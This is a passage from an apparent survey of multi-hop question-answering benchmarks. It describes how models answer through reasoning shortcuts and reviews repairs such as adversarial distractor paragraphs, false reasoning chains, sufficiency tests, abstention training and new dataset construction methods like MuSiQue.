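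Even with ideal distractors, a single-hop model would score roughly 41% on bridge questions. By the team's count, 34% of these questions need only one paragraph whatever the distractors are. On the rest, a guess among nine equally plausible paragraphs would be right about one time in nine. The retrained model scored well above 41%. One likely reason is that all 50 candidates resemble the question. A search for the bonobo question returns paragraphs about nature reserves, and if none of the 50 is about another animal, the model has nothing to confuse with the bonobo.

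### Add a paragraph with a wrong answer

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote misleading distractors instead of searching for them. They targeted word matching, which they found could answer 26 of the 50 bridge questions they read. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. The paragraph on Warrier names Tata Consultancy Services, and the paragraph on that company places its headquarters in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find the answer by looking for that word.

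Their program, AddDoc, removes the shortcut in three steps.

1. It copies the paragraph that contains the answer.
2. It replaces the answer with a similar word, here "Delhi" for "Mumbai". It picks the word from the ten closest in GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie near each other.
3. It replaces the title of the copied paragraph, which is usually the bridge entity, with a random title from the benchmark, here "Valencia Street Circuit".

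The new paragraph describes Valencia Street Circuit Limited, an Indian technology company with its headquarters in Delhi. A model that looks for a headquarters now finds two, but the correct answer is still Mumbai because Warrier never worked for the invented company. Without the third step, the text would give Tata Consultancy Services two headquarters, and the question would have no clear answer.

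A model could learn to ignore any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else in the text, so the program also adds a real paragraph that mentions the random title. Each added paragraph replaces a distractor, so the total remains ten. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found no contradictions, although with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as about 6%. They left comparison questions unchanged.

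The table gives exact match scores because F1 would give partial credit to the fake answers, which often share words with the true ones. The basic model uses the design of the 2018 baseline. The two-step model focuses on one part of the question at a time.

| Model | Normal training, original test | Normal training, altered test | Training with altered examples, original test | Training with altered examples, altered test |
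|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Basic model, also trained to mark supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step model, also trained to mark supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The basic model lost almost 16 points. In 96.3% of the cases where adding fake paragraphs turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came at least partly from a fake paragraph, so the content of those paragraphs caused most of these errors.

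Training with altered examples recovered 11 of the 16 points, but it's hard to tell what the model learned. It may have learned to check which company Warrier worked for, or to reject a technology company named after a racing circuit. Retraining a single-paragraph model on the altered examples would help separate the two explanations, as it did for Min's distractors. When Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of fake paragraphs, the retrained basic model lost another 3.5 points, so fake paragraphs could still mislead it.

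Some questions can't be fixed by adding fake paragraphs. One question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single paragraph names the film, calls it her debut and lists the producers. A fake paragraph that fit the question equally well would contradict the true answer.

### Add a complete false chain

In 2024, Bhuiya and colleagues tested three open language models on 2,000 of the AddDoc examples, whose fake paragraphs had misled models in 2019, and none of the three lost any points. One possible reason is that the fake paragraph has no connection to the rest of the text. The company in Delhi isn't linked to Warrier, so a model that looks for a link will rule it out.

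Bhuiya's team therefore created fake paragraphs in pairs, each pair forming its own chain. They took the two simpler questions that make up each HotpotQA question, changed one detail, and had GPT-4 write a paragraph to answer each altered question. For example, one HotpotQA question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes made the remake. In the false chain, Atari developed a vehicular combat game called *Road Blaster* in 1983, and Jonathan Fields remade it in 2003. This chain conflicts with the question only in the developer's name, and GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

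| Model | Change in F1 with AddDoc | Change in F1 with false chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | +1.4 | −12.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | +0.7 | −14.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | −24.4 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | not tested | −19.8 |

GPT-4 lost 14 points when four of the eight distractors were fake paragraphs. For the three open language models, fake paragraphs that formed a connected chain lowered scores more than the same number of unconnected ones. GPT-3.5 did about equally badly with both.

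These drops are harder to interpret than those from 2019. A model that answers "Jonathan Fields" may have taken both steps, identifying a game and then looking up who remade it, but overlooked a detail. Or it may have skipped the first step and picked one of the two people who remade a game in 2003. A large drop shows that a model reads carelessly, but not that it failed to combine paragraphs.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) is a benchmark that takes questions from MuSiQue and leaves them unchanged, but uses a language model to rewrite the gold paragraphs around invented people and places so that models can't rely on memory. For each question with n steps, a program then adds n false chains, each of which leaves the true chain at a different step and leads to a false answer of the same type as the true one. The table gives exact match scores.

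| Text supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 34.96 | 59.08 |
| Gold paragraphs with invented facts | 24.77 | 50.86 |
| Gold paragraphs with invented facts, plus false chains | 19.30 | 47.74 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini lost 8.2 points to the invented facts and only 3.1 to the false chains. (The paper's main comparison gives Gemini 44.27 on the full test, which would make the second loss 6.6.) A strong model of 2025 could therefore mostly follow the right chain among several plausible ones. Removing the help of memory doesn't fully explain the larger loss, because the invented facts also contradict what the model knows about real subjects in the question, and rewriting may have made some paragraphs less clear. Yun and colleagues also warn that text written by a language model may have a recognisable style, which would give models a new shortcut.

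Developers now train on such paragraphs too. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes 6,000 training questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with false paragraphs that share entities or answer types with the true chain. As more models train on false chains, a good score on tests that include them will become weaker evidence of a general ability, for the same reason that Min's retrained model recovered.

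### Remove a supporting paragraph

Trivedi and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed evidence. Their DiRe probe had shown that a model can often answer when a gold paragraph is missing. Their repair, the sufficiency transformation, makes the model recognise that something is missing. Each HotpotQA question becomes a group of three:

| Version | What the program removes | Correct response for the Radiohead question |
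|---|---|---|
| 1 | One random distractor | "Sufficient", with Yorke's birthday and the supporting facts |
| 2 | The gold paragraph on Radiohead | "Insufficient" |
| 3 | The gold paragraph on Thom Yorke | "Insufficient" |

Removing a distractor from version 1 leaves nine paragraphs in every version, so a model can't judge sufficiency from length. If the model gets any of the three sufficiency judgements wrong, it scores zero on the whole group; otherwise it gets its usual score on version 1. A model that always gives the same judgement therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random gets all three right one time in eight.

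In the Cold War example, a model that reads facts separately still picks out India's independence in 1947 when the fact about the Cold War is missing. It then picks the next best match, a war that started in 1950, as its second fact. Because it never compares the two years, it wrongly judges the text sufficient and gets no credit.

To measure how much the transformation helped, the team again trained XLNet to score as high as it could using disconnected reasoning alone. Its answer F1 was 40.7 on the transformed questions, down from 59.8 on the original HotpotQA. The team also compared the transformation with Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, using a joint score that counts both the answer and the supporting sentences.

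| Version of HotpotQA | Joint F1 by disconnected reasoning |
|---|---|
| With Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs | 47 |
| With the sufficiency transformation | 36 |
| With both | 33 |

Combining the two lowers the score by only three more points than the transformation alone. The comparison also somewhat favours the transformation, because a transformed question requires three correct judgements as well as the answer, and any extra task lowers scores. Trivedi's team tested whether requiring several correct answers lowers the score by itself. They made three copies of each question, removed a different distractor from each, and required correct answers on all three. The score barely fell, but these copies did not include a new task like judging sufficiency.

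A score of 40.7 is still high for a model that never connects the facts, but a model can reach it by counting relevant paragraphs. A one-paragraph version of XLNet labels the text sufficient if at least two paragraphs look relevant. Its F1 fell from 67.4 on the original questions to 44.1 on the transformed ones. Counting works because HotpotQA always has exactly two gold paragraphs, and removing one usually leaves only one that looks relevant. Adding false chains should make counting less useful, because a fake paragraph can be counted in place of the removed one.

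Some of the "insufficient" labels are also debatable. A reader can answer the Kaiser Ventures question from the paragraph on the company alone, but the transformation marks that text as insufficient. The crowd workers who checked for substitute paragraphs almost never accepted one gold paragraph and a distractor as enough. They probably expected the text to support everything in the question, while Min's team asked only whether a reader could find the answer. Anyone who uses the transformation with a language model should say in the instructions that every part of the question needs support.

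### Train models not to answer without evidence

The same altered texts can be used to improve a model instead of a benchmark. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, without human labels for the supporting facts. Their method creates examples that contain the answer but not its evidence, for instance by keeping only the sentence with the answer and adding unrelated text. To find the real evidence, it starts with the answer sentence and repeatedly adds the sentence that most raises the model's confidence when present and most lowers it when absent. In the training data, this found 87% of the sentences that people had marked as supporting facts, but 39% of the sentences it picked had not been marked.

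Simply penalising a model for answering confidently without evidence would also make it less confident when the evidence is there. Lee's team therefore trained a second answering component to take the shortcuts and pushed the main one to give different answers. They tested the resulting model on all of HotpotQA's development set and on the 1,653 of its 7,405 questions for which a single-paragraph model earned no credit.

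| Training | F1, all questions | F1, 1,653 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence examples | 66.42 | 40.75 |
| With examples that lack the evidence | 68.51 | 40.78 |
| With both kinds of example | 70.21 | 44.57 |

On the hard questions, training the model to give low confidence to answers without evidence improved its results only when it was also trained to recognize the evidence.

Recent work has concentrated on teaching language models to decline to answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. A version trained only on answerable examples still answered every test question after the researchers removed all the supporting documents. Adding training examples in which the right response is "Insufficient information" cut the share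 it answered from 100% to 0%, and accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 66%.

But when Li's team left one supporting document in place and removed the rest of the chain, the retrained model still answered 83% of the time. It had learned to decline when the evidence was gone, but usually not when only part of the chain was left, which is when a shortcut can still produce an answer. *CLADE* (2026) found a similar weakness on questions about single facts. Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.8% of questions when the page didn't mention the fact, but only 55.3% when the page gave a vaguer version of it.

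Training on broken chains seems to reduce unsupported answers. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, arranged the text for each question in four levels: unrelated, partial, just sufficient, and sufficient with extra material. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to decline at the first two levels, which it then did 93% of the time, and to answer at the last two. On separate unanswerable questions from the same benchmarks, it gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a version trained only to answer. However, its F1 on ordinary questions was 58.4 instead of 66.0, because it also declined 23% of the questions it could have answered. The study used one small model and a single training run, and a program judged the answers.

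Telling a model to decline is easier than training it to, but less reliable. In Li's test, Qwen3-8B without that training was instructed to decline, but it still answered 17% of the HotpotQA questions that had no support and got only 47% of the answerable ones right. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that such instructions fail with small models when a passage gives a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one. A model that gives this wrong answer isn't taking a shortcut, because it is answering from the passage.

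### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Shortcut it blocks | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors picked by a single-hop model | Matching the answer type | A retrained single-hop model | Training that model and running it on 50 paragraphs per question |
| Altered copies of the answer paragraph | Matching words | Language models since 2024 | Very low, since a simple program writes them |
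| Complete false chains | Matching types or words | Models trained on similar chains | A language model to write them, the simpler questions behind each question, and checks by hand |
| Invented facts | Memory of the answer | Shortcuts within the text | A language model to rewrite the gold paragraphs, with a risk of new artefacts |
| Sufficiency groups | Finding facts separately | Counting relevant paragraphs | Marked supporting facts and three runs per question |

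Sufficiency groups with a false chain in every version are probably the best combination for a current language model, because the false chain makes counting harder and the missing paragraph penalizes guessing. The instructions must allow the model to say that the text is insufficient, unlike those for the DiRe probe. The number of versions grows quickly with the length of the question, since a question with n supporting facts needs 2ⁿ − 1 versions, or 15 for a four-step question.

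False chains need the most checking. Bhuiya's team read all 132 examples in which they had changed a detail other than a name and discarded 13 because the new paragraphs contradicted the gold ones. If a tenth of a test's questions have two defensible answers, a drop of several points may come from the test rather than the model.

None of these repairs works on a question that a single paragraph answers, like the one about Jennifer Kent's film. The only option is to drop such questions, and a strict filter leaves a small benchmark. Lee's filter removed 78% of HotpotQA's development set. Because it relied on one model's failures, some of the questions it kept may be hard for reasons unrelated to combining paragraphs.

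## Build questions that need every step

Changing the paragraphs supplied with HotpotQA's questions can't fix the questions that one paragraph can answer, so several teams have written new multi-hop questions under rules meant to prevent shortcuts. HotpotQA's faults suggest checking how each team paired its documents and whether it tested the finished questions on a model that can't combine documents.

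### Templates filled from a database

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wrote a program to generate the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultihopQA (*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*). It fills question templates with facts from Wikidata and uses the entities' Wikipedia summaries as gold paragraphs.

| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins? | 57,989 |
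| Compositional | Why did the founder of the fashion line Versus die? | 86,979 |
| Inference | Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter? | 7,478 |
| Bridge-comparison | Which film has the older director, *La La Land* or *Tenet*? | 40,160 |

The inference questions rely on 28 logical rules, such as

father(a, b) and father(b, c) ⇒ grandfather(a, c)

One paragraph names the earl's father, and the other names the father's own father. The question mentions neither step, so a reader has to know that a grandfather is a parent's father to see that the question takes two steps.

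To guard against shortcuts, the team dropped every comparison template that Min's analysis of HotpotQA had shown to be at least sometimes answerable from one paragraph. For questions with a bridge entity, the program also required the first paragraph to mention the bridge entity but not the answer.

Under this second rule, the first paragraph alone is never enough to answer the question, but the second paragraph alone still can be. If only one paragraph in the set explains how a fashion designer died, a reader can answer the question about Versus without learning who founded it. The distractors are of the same types as the gold paragraphs, which makes this shortcut harder to use but doesn't rule it out.

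A single-hop BERT model scored an F1 of 55.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 64.6 on HotpotQA, and Ho and colleagues took the difference as evidence that their questions need more multi-hop reasoning. But they had already used a single-hop model to sort the questions, putting every question it solved into the training data and drawing the development and test sets from the rest. That model solved 154,878 questions, 80% of the total. Some of these were lucky guesses between two options, but the rules alone clearly did not stop a single-hop model from solving many questions.

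This sorting can also distort the test. Among questions with two options, it keeps those the single-hop model got wrong, so another model with the same biases will do worse than chance. This may be why a version of HotpotQA's 2018 baseline scored only 27.9 on the comparison questions in the test set.

Templates also make the questions uniform. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) trained a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it picked out the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0 and gave the answer with an F1 of 50.1, compared with 67.6 and 18.4 on HotpotQA. The model had presumably learned what kinds of paragraph and fact the templates ask about.

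The range of subjects is narrow too. The team wrote its comparison templates for the 50 most popular entities in Wikipedia, apparently meaning kinds of entity, such as people and films. Of all answers, 73% are a yes or no, a date, a film or a person. Models may be able to answer questions about familiar subjects from memory, and Gemini 3 Flash answered as large a share of these questions without documents as it did of HotpotQA's.

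The program also makes mistakes that a human writer would not, because it checks that a name from Wikidata appears in the article but not that the article states the same relation. Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of the activist Rakel Dink, but the sentence the program chose says only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. The team found mismatches like this in 8 of 100 sampled questions.

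### How MuSiQue joins single questions

The group that built the DiRe probe also built MuSiQue. They joined questions that each need one paragraph into chains of two to four steps, which let them test each step before anyone wrote the full question.

A multi-hop benchmark should make working through every step more successful than skipping to the last one. Let p be the chance that a model answers a step correctly when it has the previous answer, and r the chance that it answers the last step correctly without it. Working through all k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, while skipping to the last step can succeed with probability r, however long the chain is. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, working through the steps is better on a two-step question, at 0.81 against 0.7, but skipping is better on a four-step question, since 0.9⁴ is only 0.66. The benchmark therefore needs r to be smaller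 than pᵏ.

The team turned this into a condition on every question. If M is a strong trained model, C is the text supplied, and step i depends on the answer to step j, then

M(step i with the answer to step j hidden, C) ≠ the answer to step i

M(step i, no text) ≠ the answer to step i

The first line blocks shortcuts and must hold for every link between two steps, while the second blocks answers from memory and must hold for every step.

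The question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" shows how the pipeline works.

1. The team collected single-hop questions from five public datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. They dropped questions on which none of five trained models earned any credit, since these probably had labelling errors.
2. A program looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, which fits "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Three automatic checks, one of them with the entity linker BLINK, tested whether both mentions meant the same person.
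3. Trained models then tried to skip a step. They answered the first question with no text, and the program rejected it if their average F1 was 0.5 or more. They answered the second question with the name hidden, as in "Who succeeded ___?", given its paragraph and nine distractors. If they usually still found Hifikepunye Pohamba, the program rejected the pair. About 75% of first questions survived, but only 26.5% of second questions did.
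4. The program linked the surviving pairs into six shapes of two, three or four steps. In some shapes, a step needs the answers to two earlier ones.
5. It divided the chains so that training questions shared no single-hop question, intermediate answer or paragraph with the development and test questions.
6. It gave each question 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, it searched with the single-hop questions after deleting the intermediate answers, so the results tend to resemble the later steps. It searched only among paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions. A distractor here might describe who succeeded some other president.
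7. Crowd workers read each chain and wrote one natural question that needed all of it. They also rejected the 8% of pairs in which the two names did not match. The team paid per question and read 10 to 20 of each worker's examples after every batch.
8. Each question received an unanswerable twin. The program picked one step at random and made sure that its answer appeared in none of the 20 paragraphs.

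The result was 24,814 answerable questions, of which 16,899 have two steps, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. The unanswerable versions are stricter than the ones the same group had made from HotpotQA by removing a gold paragraph. Because the program has each intermediate answer, it can also remove any other paragraph that contains it. One member of the team judged 50 random examples and agreed with the answerability label on 45.

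### What the filters achieved

The team compared MuSiQue with 20,000 randomly sampled training questions from each of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They trained the same model designs on each benchmark and had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each. The table gives answer F1.

| Who or what answered | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
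| Best model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

People outscored the best model by 28 points on MuSiQue, 10 on HotpotQA and 3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The single-paragraph model scored about half as high on MuSiQue as on the other two.

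These figures make MuSiQue look better protected against shortcuts than it is, because every model scored lower on it. The disconnected score came from a model that first selects paragraphs and then reads them. With the full text, this model scored 74.9 on HotpotQA, 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. Disconnected reasoning could therefore reach 92%, 80% and 80% of the model's full-text score. By this measure, MuSiQue is better than HotpotQA but no better than 2WikiMultihopQA. The single-paragraph model's share was lower on MuSiQue, at 68%, than on HotpotQA (87%) or 2WikiMultihopQA (76%).

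Part of the gap between people and models comes from the filter, which kept questions that models of this kind had failed. The filter can't explain the whole gap, because a recurrent network of a quite different design scored much lower on MuSiQue (13.6) than on HotpotQA (51.0).

Scores by number of steps support the calculation with p and r. A model that broke the question into steps and answered them in turn scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three and 28.1 on four, a fall like the one that pᵏ predicts. A model that read everything at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps, as one would expect from a model that often goes straight to the last step.

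The team also rebuilt the benchmark without some of its protections.

| Version of MuSiQue | F1, one paragraph | F1, whole text |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| No filter for steps that a model can skip | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Random split into training and test | 85.1 | 87.3 |

The split had the largest effect. With a random split, the same single-hop questions appear in both the training and test sets, and even the model given no question scored 69.5. A designer who checks every question for shortcuts but splits the data at random can lose nearly all the benefit. The figure for the missing filter is less certain, because a program, not crowd workers, wrote those questions, and its wording may have been easier.

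When the test includes an unanswerable version of each question, a model earns credit for an answer only if it correctly judges whether each version can be answered. Under this rule, the single-paragraph model's score fell to 2.3, while the score of the model that selects paragraphs and then reads them fell from 52.3 to 34.8 on the test set.

### What MuSiQue leaves in place

How well the filter works depends on the models used to run it. When the team repeated it with models trained on the finished data, 79.0% of the later steps passed, so a model could still answer about a fifth of them without the earlier answer.

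Memory is now the larger problem, because the source questions and their Wikipedia paragraphs were public before MuSiQue existed. Keeping MuSiQue's training and test questions apart doesn't stop a language model from using what it learned from the web. The filter checked for memorized answers only on first steps, and only with models from around 2020, which often couldn't name Namibia's first president unaided. A current model is likely to know both presidents. GPT-5 got a quarter of MuSiQue's questions exactly right without documents.

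Tao and colleagues found in their deletion test that removing one piece of evidence rarely changes a correct answer. They also tried to rebuild MuSiQue so that removing one piece would change the answer. Their method, REALHOP, makes two kinds of change to a question and its text.

- It gives the people, places and works in the chain invented names and adds the matching facts to the original passages. It splits some facts into several pieces that a reader has to put together.
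- For each step it adds a complete competing chain that fails on one relation. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is in the Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in the West Museum. A reader who only looks for a manuscript in a museum now finds two.

They measured each change on 73 questions with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The last column is the Behavioral Necessity Rate from their deletion test, which is higher when the models depend on more of the evidence.

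| Version | Accuracy with full text | Necessity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names and rewritten facts | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| The same, plus competing chains | 82.8% | 91.3% |

About half of the improvement came before the team added any competing chain. This suggests that much of what looked like shortcut-taking on MuSiQue was models answering from memory, though splitting the facts probably contributed too. Across all 790 rebuilt questions, the rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and accuracy stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%.

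The rate is this high partly because removing a piece of the true chain still leaves a complete false chain in the text, which leads the model to a wrong answer. Even with the full text, about two thirds of the models' wrong answers were the end points of planned false chains. The result shows that the models needed every piece of evidence to answer correctly, which a designer can control, but it doesn't show how they used that evidence.

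The same method also separates models that score similarly on ordinary questions. Tao's team built 216 questions into long documents from LongBench v2, an existing test of reading long texts. Sixteen models scored between 58.3% and 72.2% on the multiple-choice source questions and between 35.2% and 94.4% on the new ones, which were also multiple-choice.

### Language models as question writers

MuSiQue's crowd workers cost about $11,000, or $440 per thousand questions. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HopWeaver*, estimate that a language model can write a thousand for about $8. Their program does not need links or a database to pair documents. It picks a random Wikipedia article, has a language model choose a bridge entity and write a search query q, and ranks each candidate document d by

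score(d) = λ₁ · sim(q, d) − λ₂ · sim(d, source article) − λ₃ · sim(d, closest document already chosen)

Here sim measures similarity and the three λs are weights. The first term favours documents that match the query, and the other two penalise those that repeat what the program already has. Choosing documents this way avoids HotpotQA's dependence on hyperlinks. The language model then writes one question from each document and joins the questions. The rules forbid any document that links the start of the chain directly to its end.

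Under that rule, one document can still contain the whole chain. The method's example asks who directed the film in which Tom Hanks plays Chuck Noland. An ordinary article on *Cast Away* gives the cast, the character and the director, so a reader can answer the question from that article alone.

To check for shortcuts, Shen and colleagues asked five language models to judge whether each question needed several documents. The judges accepted 96.4% of the bridge questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92.8% of HotpotQA's and 91.2% of MuSiQue's. In the 2026 version, they report that people agreed with the judges' rankings 94% of the time.

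The judges' verdicts do not measure shortcuts, though. The judges rated MuSiQue slightly below HotpotQA, even though a single-paragraph model scores half as much on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA. Their 92.8% for HotpotQA is close to the 92% that Yang's team found by hand, probably because both assessed what a full justification needs.

The team also had GPT-4o answer the questions with and without the documents. The documents raised its F1 from 40.5 to 65.0 on bridge questions and from 70.5 to 94.2 on comparison questions, but GPT-4o already did well on comparison questions without them. The team did not test any model with only one of the two documents, which would reveal a shortcut.

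In *BMGQ*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim for much harder questions. Their program starts from an entity that will be the answer and follows the links in its Wikipedia article. A language model checks that the text supports some relation between the starting entity and each linked one, and the program repeats the process from the new entities. It then writes vague clues, starting with the entities furthest from the answer and working inwards, with "a major East Asian carrier" in place of Japan Airlines. If most of the models tested still find the answer, the program makes the clues vaguer.

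Building questions by following links reintroduces the artefact created by HotpotQA's construction, and the relations between linked items can be weak. In one example, the program recorded an actor as an "attribute" of Japan Airlines because the airline had painted his picture on a plane.

Adding clues also doesn't make more steps necessary. One of the questions describes a camera maker by its merger, a product, its sale to a state agency, the murder of that agency's head and the history of the country's ruling party. A reader who recognises the company from the first two clues can ignore the rest, just as a reader of HotpotQA's Kaiser Ventures question can ignore the description of the founder. The team checks that each question is difficult and has one answer, but doesn't report testing whether every clue is necessary.

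*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends two-step MuSiQue questions to four steps, using facts from Wikidata. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new steps, and at least one step in each question is a calculation. Reviewers spent about 300 hours correcting 1,172 candidates and kept 967 for the test. Models answer from memory, so the benchmark does not test whether they can combine documents, but it includes the answer to every step.

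One question asks which political party was founded in the country of the author of *Candida* a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-person committees can be formed from seven people, which is 35. The reader should identify George Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then calculate 1968 − 35 = 1933 and choose Fine Gael. But in the multiple-choice version, all four options are Irish parties, so the first two steps are unnecessary.

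The reviewers looked for leaks like this and gave the questions an average of 4.18 out of 5 for hiding the answer. On their scale, a 4 means background details may let a model narrow the options by elimination.

The recorded steps allow a further check that the team did not make. Given the right answers to earlier steps, GPT-5.4 got 85.6%, 87.0%, 84.8% and 66.1% of the four steps right when it answered directly. If it needed every step and its errors were independent, it would answer

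0.856 × 0.870 × 0.848 × 0.661 = 0.417

or about 42% of the full questions. It answered 49.2%. Skipped steps could explain the difference, but so could guessing among four options or errors that cluster on the same questions.

### Chains that people build outside Wikipedia

*LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds files from Data.gov, the US government's open data site, to move away from Wikipedia's structure. Its collection has about 40 million documents with no consistent links among them. An annotator picks a document, writes a question about it, and then searches for another document that supports a question depending on the first answer. The 1,007 finished tasks use about 13 documents each on average.

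Reviewers check that each answer is needed for the next question. They also remove words that would give away which file a question needs, such as "vadir", the name of New York's school-violence records, which also appears in the file name. This guards against word matching, a common shortcut in HotpotQA.

However, there are fewer dependent steps than documents. One task asks the reader to find schools near a Brooklyn neighbourhood, keep those whose classes were small from 2008 to 2011, and choose the one with the fewest violent incidents. The class-size records account for three of the eight steps, apparently one for each school year. A reader could check the years in any order, and skipping one may not change the answer. Only deleting the documents one at a time would show which are needed to get the answer.

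All seven models that Wang's team tested scored below 35%, though newer models may do better. GPT-5.2's answers matched exactly on 18.4% of the questions. Most failures came from not finding or opening the right files, so the score mainly measures search, as in HotpotQA's full-wiki setting.

Sources outside Wikipedia have their own shortcuts. *MechReason* (2026), a mechanical engineering benchmark, notes that scientific papers often confirm their conclusions in later figures and tables. A model can read the conclusion there without following the argument that led to it. The benchmark therefore separates the evidence for the reasoning from the evidence that verifies the result.

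### Questions to answer before release

The designers of a new benchmark can settle most of these questions with a few days of computing, before anyone publishes a score on it.

1. **What brought the documents together?** If the answer is links, shared entities or database relations, a system can search by the same route. The designers should publish the procedure and include some questions that people wrote without it.
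2. **Can a current model answer a step when the previous answer is hidden?** The test has to use the finished questions and a model that did not take part in the filtering. MuSiQue's makers did most of this and could report that 79% of later steps passed.
3. **How much of its score does a restricted model keep?** The same model should answer with one paragraph, with no question and with no documents. The designers should divide each result by its normal score, because a hard benchmark lowers all of them.
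4. **What do the training and test sets share?** Different final questions are not enough. The sets should also have no intermediate answers, single-hop questions or paragraphs in common.
5. **Does every supporting fact matter?** Deleting each one in turn should make current models fail, and deleting the same amount of irrelevant text should not.
6. **Does the answer format reveal a step?** Multiple-choice options should be consistent with several answers to the earlier steps. In the question about *Candida*, that would mean parties from several countries.
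7. **How many questions have a wrong answer or more than one right answer?** If reviewers check n random questions and find no fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 clean questions to bring the limit down to 1%.
8. **When will the test expire?** Public questions end up in training data. The designers can keep a private test set and rerun the test without documents on each new generation of models, and retire the questions once those scores climb.
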